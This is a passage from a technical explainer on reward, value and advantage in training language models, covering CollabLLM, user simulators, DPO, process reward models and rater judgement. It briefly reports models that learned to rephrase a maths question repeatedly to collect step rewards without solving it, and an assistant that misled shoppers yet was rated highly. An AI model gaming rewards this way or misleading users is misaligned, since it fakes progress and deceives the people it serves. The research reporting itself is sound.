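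The table shows F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the expected answers it found, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | No preference training | Ranked by the single-reply reward model | Ranked after the next exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |

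Waiting one exchange before ranking the questions helped every model, but some of the gain may have come from using the known answers to produce the rankings in the last column. The reward model was a general one that had no information about the task. Looking ahead was also not enough by itself. When the researchers ranked questions by how probable the expected answers became after the next exchange, Llama 2 scored only 27.2, slightly worse than with the reward model.

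All of these models had to ask a question every time. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering asked 56 per cent of the time. In 53.7 per cent of cases, its decisions matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous, compared with 52.1 per cent for random decisions with the same rate of asking.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. They score a reply by simulating the next few turns and averaging the quality of the resulting conversations:

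$$\text{score}(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{conversation so far},\;y,\;\text{later turns})\big]$$

This is an action value, with all of the reward coming at the end. $R$ has three parts: how well the conversation achieved the user's goal, a penalty for length, and a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and is given the goal, which the assistant has to find out.

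One of their examples shows reward and value in conflict. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code at once, but the code also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other asks about the user's preferences. A language model that judged immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored clearly higher on the measure that covered the next two or three turns.

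Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on these scores. The table compares one of their trained versions with the original model and with the original model instructed to ask questions.

| Task and measure | Original | Told to ask questions | Trained to look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents, similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing code, per cent that passes the tests | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
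| Solving maths problems, per cent correct | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

A separate test on document editing varied only the training signal. Scores based on later turns worked better than scores based on the immediate reply, and looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and cost. This is the clearest evidence that the forecast itself helped, although the users were simulated.

They also had 201 people on Mechanical Turk write documents with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained assistant than with the original, and people spent 10.4 per cent less time. But no group used an assistant trained on immediate scores, so we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from looking ahead rather than from training of any kind. Some users complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given. On a set of ambiguous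 and unambiguous questions from another source, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. It also asked more often on the unambiguous ones, 28 per cent of the time compared with 10 per cent.

### Who the simulated user is

In a conversation, most of the assistant's world is the user, so a simulated user is in effect a belief about how the world responds, and that belief can be wrong. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much this matters. They trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to act like a user, and another was the same model after further training on what people had written in real chats. Language models judged each finished conversation,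 and their judgement was the assistant's reward.

In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51 per cent of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 58 per cent. The role-playing model was too cooperative and predictable, so the assistant learned what its replies lead to in conversations unlike those with real people. Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing model, but their assistant did please real users. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results differed.

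A poor simulator can also go unnoticed when the final reward looks right. In tests of agents that handle customer requests, *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that some simulated users volunteered too much information. With these users, agents that completed the task earned the same reward but asked fewer questions and made about one fewer tool call on average. Training on those conversations would presumably teach agents to ask fewer questions, though the tests did not include training.

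One way to avoid inventing the user's behaviour is to predict it from records. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a value model for a mental-health service that predicts what real users do next, such as their next few messages or whether they return within a set number of days. These predictions are used in place of an outcome that takes a long time to observe. The problem with the hypothetical AI therapist from earlier applies here too, since a patient may stop returning when the treatment has worked.

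### Tokens and direct preference optimization

So far, each action has been a whole reply. But a language model produces a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and engineers often treat this as a reinforcement learning task of its own. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward comes with the last token. Knox and colleagues warn against confusing this task with the one in which each action is a whole reply. The user doesn't respond between tokens, so even a perfect forecast of the model's remaining tokens doesn't predict how the conversation will go or what the user will need next.

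The distinction is useful for understanding direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its goal is the usual one in this field: the model should give answers with a high reward but stay close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before this training. A number $\beta$ sets the penalty for straying. The best policy under this goal has a known form:

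$$\pi^{*}(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the value of the prompt, the most that any policy can earn there after paying the penalty. The log-ratio is therefore the reward minus the value of the prompt, which is an advantage. (It can be above zero, unlike the optimal advantages in earlier sections, because the penalty lowers the value of the prompt but is not part of the log-ratio.)

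Both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels when the engineer puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. If the rater preferred $y^{+}$ to $y^{-}$, the loss is

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_i\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_i^{+}|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{+}|x_i)}\,-\,\log\frac{\pi(y_i^{-}|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{-}|x_i)}\right)}}$$

Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, and raters choose one of them 88 per cent of the time. The trained model gives that answer 88 per cent of the time with $\beta=1$ and almost always with $\beta=0.1$.

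Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that the same reading works for single tokens:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^{*}(s_{t+1})-V^{*}(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is potential shaping again, so its sum over a complete answer is the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Advantages therefore predict the same preferences as rewards, as long as both answers start from the same prompt and run to their end.

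Suppose a user asks for an address, and the model answers with a street and a number. The right answer, Park 12, has a reward of 2, and the other three possible addresses have a reward of 0. The reference policy assigns equal probability to all four, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Answer | Advantage of the street | Advantage of the number | Total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park 12 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.05 | 2 |
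| Park 14 | 0.48 | −1.43 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Mill 12 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Mill 14 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.95 | 0 |

The three wrong answers have the same total reward, but the advantages show where each one went wrong. "Park" scores well before the model has received any reward, because the model can still give the right answer after it. After "Mill", no number can make the answer right.

The rater never judged half an address, so the forecast behind these numbers did not come from the rater. Rafailov and colleagues start by assuming that raters add up rewards, and their derivation still arrives at advantages. Their result describes how DPO represents what it has learned and is not evidence about how people judge.

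Enough comparisons of complete answers would in principle determine these numbers, because the probabilities of all the answers fix the probability of each token, but in practice a model sees only a few answers per prompt. To test whether a trained model could still locate a mistake, Rafailov and colleagues gave it a summary of a post about a job interview, then changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The scores fell at the wrong words and hardly changed elsewhere. This result is encouraging, but it is based on inspecting examples. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) points out that the labels cover only whole answers, not partial ones, which makes the best token-by-token policy hard to reach in training. The robot-arm experiments with long clips had the same difficulty.

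### Steps in a chain of reasoning

When a model solves a maths problem in written steps, a program can check the final answer but can't tell which steps were good. Engineers therefore train models to score each step. Early versions learned from people who marked steps as correct or incorrect. Later ones avoid this expense by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and calculating the share of correct answers, which is an action value.

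Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step should be scored by how much it changes the success rate, which is its advantage. Suppose that one partial solution leads to the right answer 60 per cent of the time, and the next step lowers this to 55. Another succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and the next step raises this to 50. Action value is the success rate after the step, so it ranks the harmful step higher, at 0.55 against 0.50, because that step started from a better position. Advantage ranks the helpful step higher, at +0.20 against −0.05. A search program that ranks by action value and can keep only a few partial solutions may discard the one that is making progress.

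Success rates also fail when used as rewards. If a strong solver finishes the solutions and succeeds from almost anywhere, a step that only restates the question has a success rate near 1, although it achieves nothing. Setlur and colleagues found that models trained on such scores learned to rephrase the question repeatedly without solving it. This closely resembles the agent stuck at the instrumental goal, since a restatement has a high value and the model can always write another. The scores came from a program, so the finding shows that value is a dangerous reward in practice, but not that human judgements lead to this problem.

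Advantages avoid the trap because their sum over a complete solution is 1 or 0, depending on the answer, minus the success rate at the start. Extra steps add nothing to the total. The remaining question is whose success rate to use. The model's own would be pointless, because ordinary reinforcement learning already works out advantages under the current policy. Setlur and colleagues use another policy, the *prover*, and combine its advantage with the model's own action value:

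$$\text{score}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\mu$ is the prover and $\alpha$ is a weight. The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose the model succeeds 10 per cent of the time after one step and 30 per cent after another. A prover that makes four attempts and keeps any right answer succeeds 34 and 76 per cent of the time after the same steps, which doubles the gap. With 32 attempts, it succeeds 97 and nearly 100 per cent of the time, and the gap almost disappears.

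In experiments with Google's Gemma models on competition maths, search worked best with four attempts. Searching with the combined score was over 8 per cent more accurate than generating complete solutions and picking the one that a trained checker rated highest. Training with the combined score took about a sixth as much data as rewarding the final answer alone. For the largest of the three models, a smaller model was a better prover than the model itself.

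The same breakdown of value now appears in work on agents that use tools over many turns. *RTPO* (2026) divides a turn's value into its immediate reward and the value of what follows, and notes that the immediate reward is often zero until the last turn. The difference in value between a good turn and a bad one then comes almost entirely from predictions of later reward.

### What people judge when they rate text

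Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) claim in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people who compare unfinished reasoning imagine how it will continue and compare that with what the writer could have done instead. They can therefore prefer a chain of steps that has earned no reward so far to one that has, but may reverse that choice if they expect the promising chain to go wrong later. To allow for this, the method scores a step by DPO's log-ratio minus a penalty for how far the policy that continues the reasoning departs from the best one.

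They report better results than earlier methods on maths problems and human preference datasets. Their account of how people judge draws on older psychology research about imagined futures and missed alternatives, and the better training results support it only indirectly. A method can improve training because its formula suits the learner, whether or not it describes how people judge, as regret did in the delivery study even with ideal raters. People who mark steps as correct or incorrect also aren't judging whether each step makes progress, since simply restating the problem counts as correct.

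Preference data on whole conversations often allow only a limited test of the distinction because, as *MUSIC* (2025) observes, standard datasets mostly compare conversations that differ only in the last turn. *MUSIC* creates pairs that differ throughout, but it checks the resulting reward model against the judgements of another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. *InterMT* (2025) is more promising because it uses human preferences about both single turns and complete conversations, which include text and images. It would suggest that people were looking ahead if their choice of a turn predicted which conversation they later preferred, even when the other reply was more useful at the time.

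As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published that comparison or another direct test of whether chat raters judge a reply by its reward or its value. The shopping study of hindsight feedback comes closest, but it doesn't show why people rated the misleading assistant so highly before they knew the outcome. They may have made no forecast, or made one and believed what the assistant told them. Asking them to predict the outcome before they rated the assistant would have helped distinguish these explanations.
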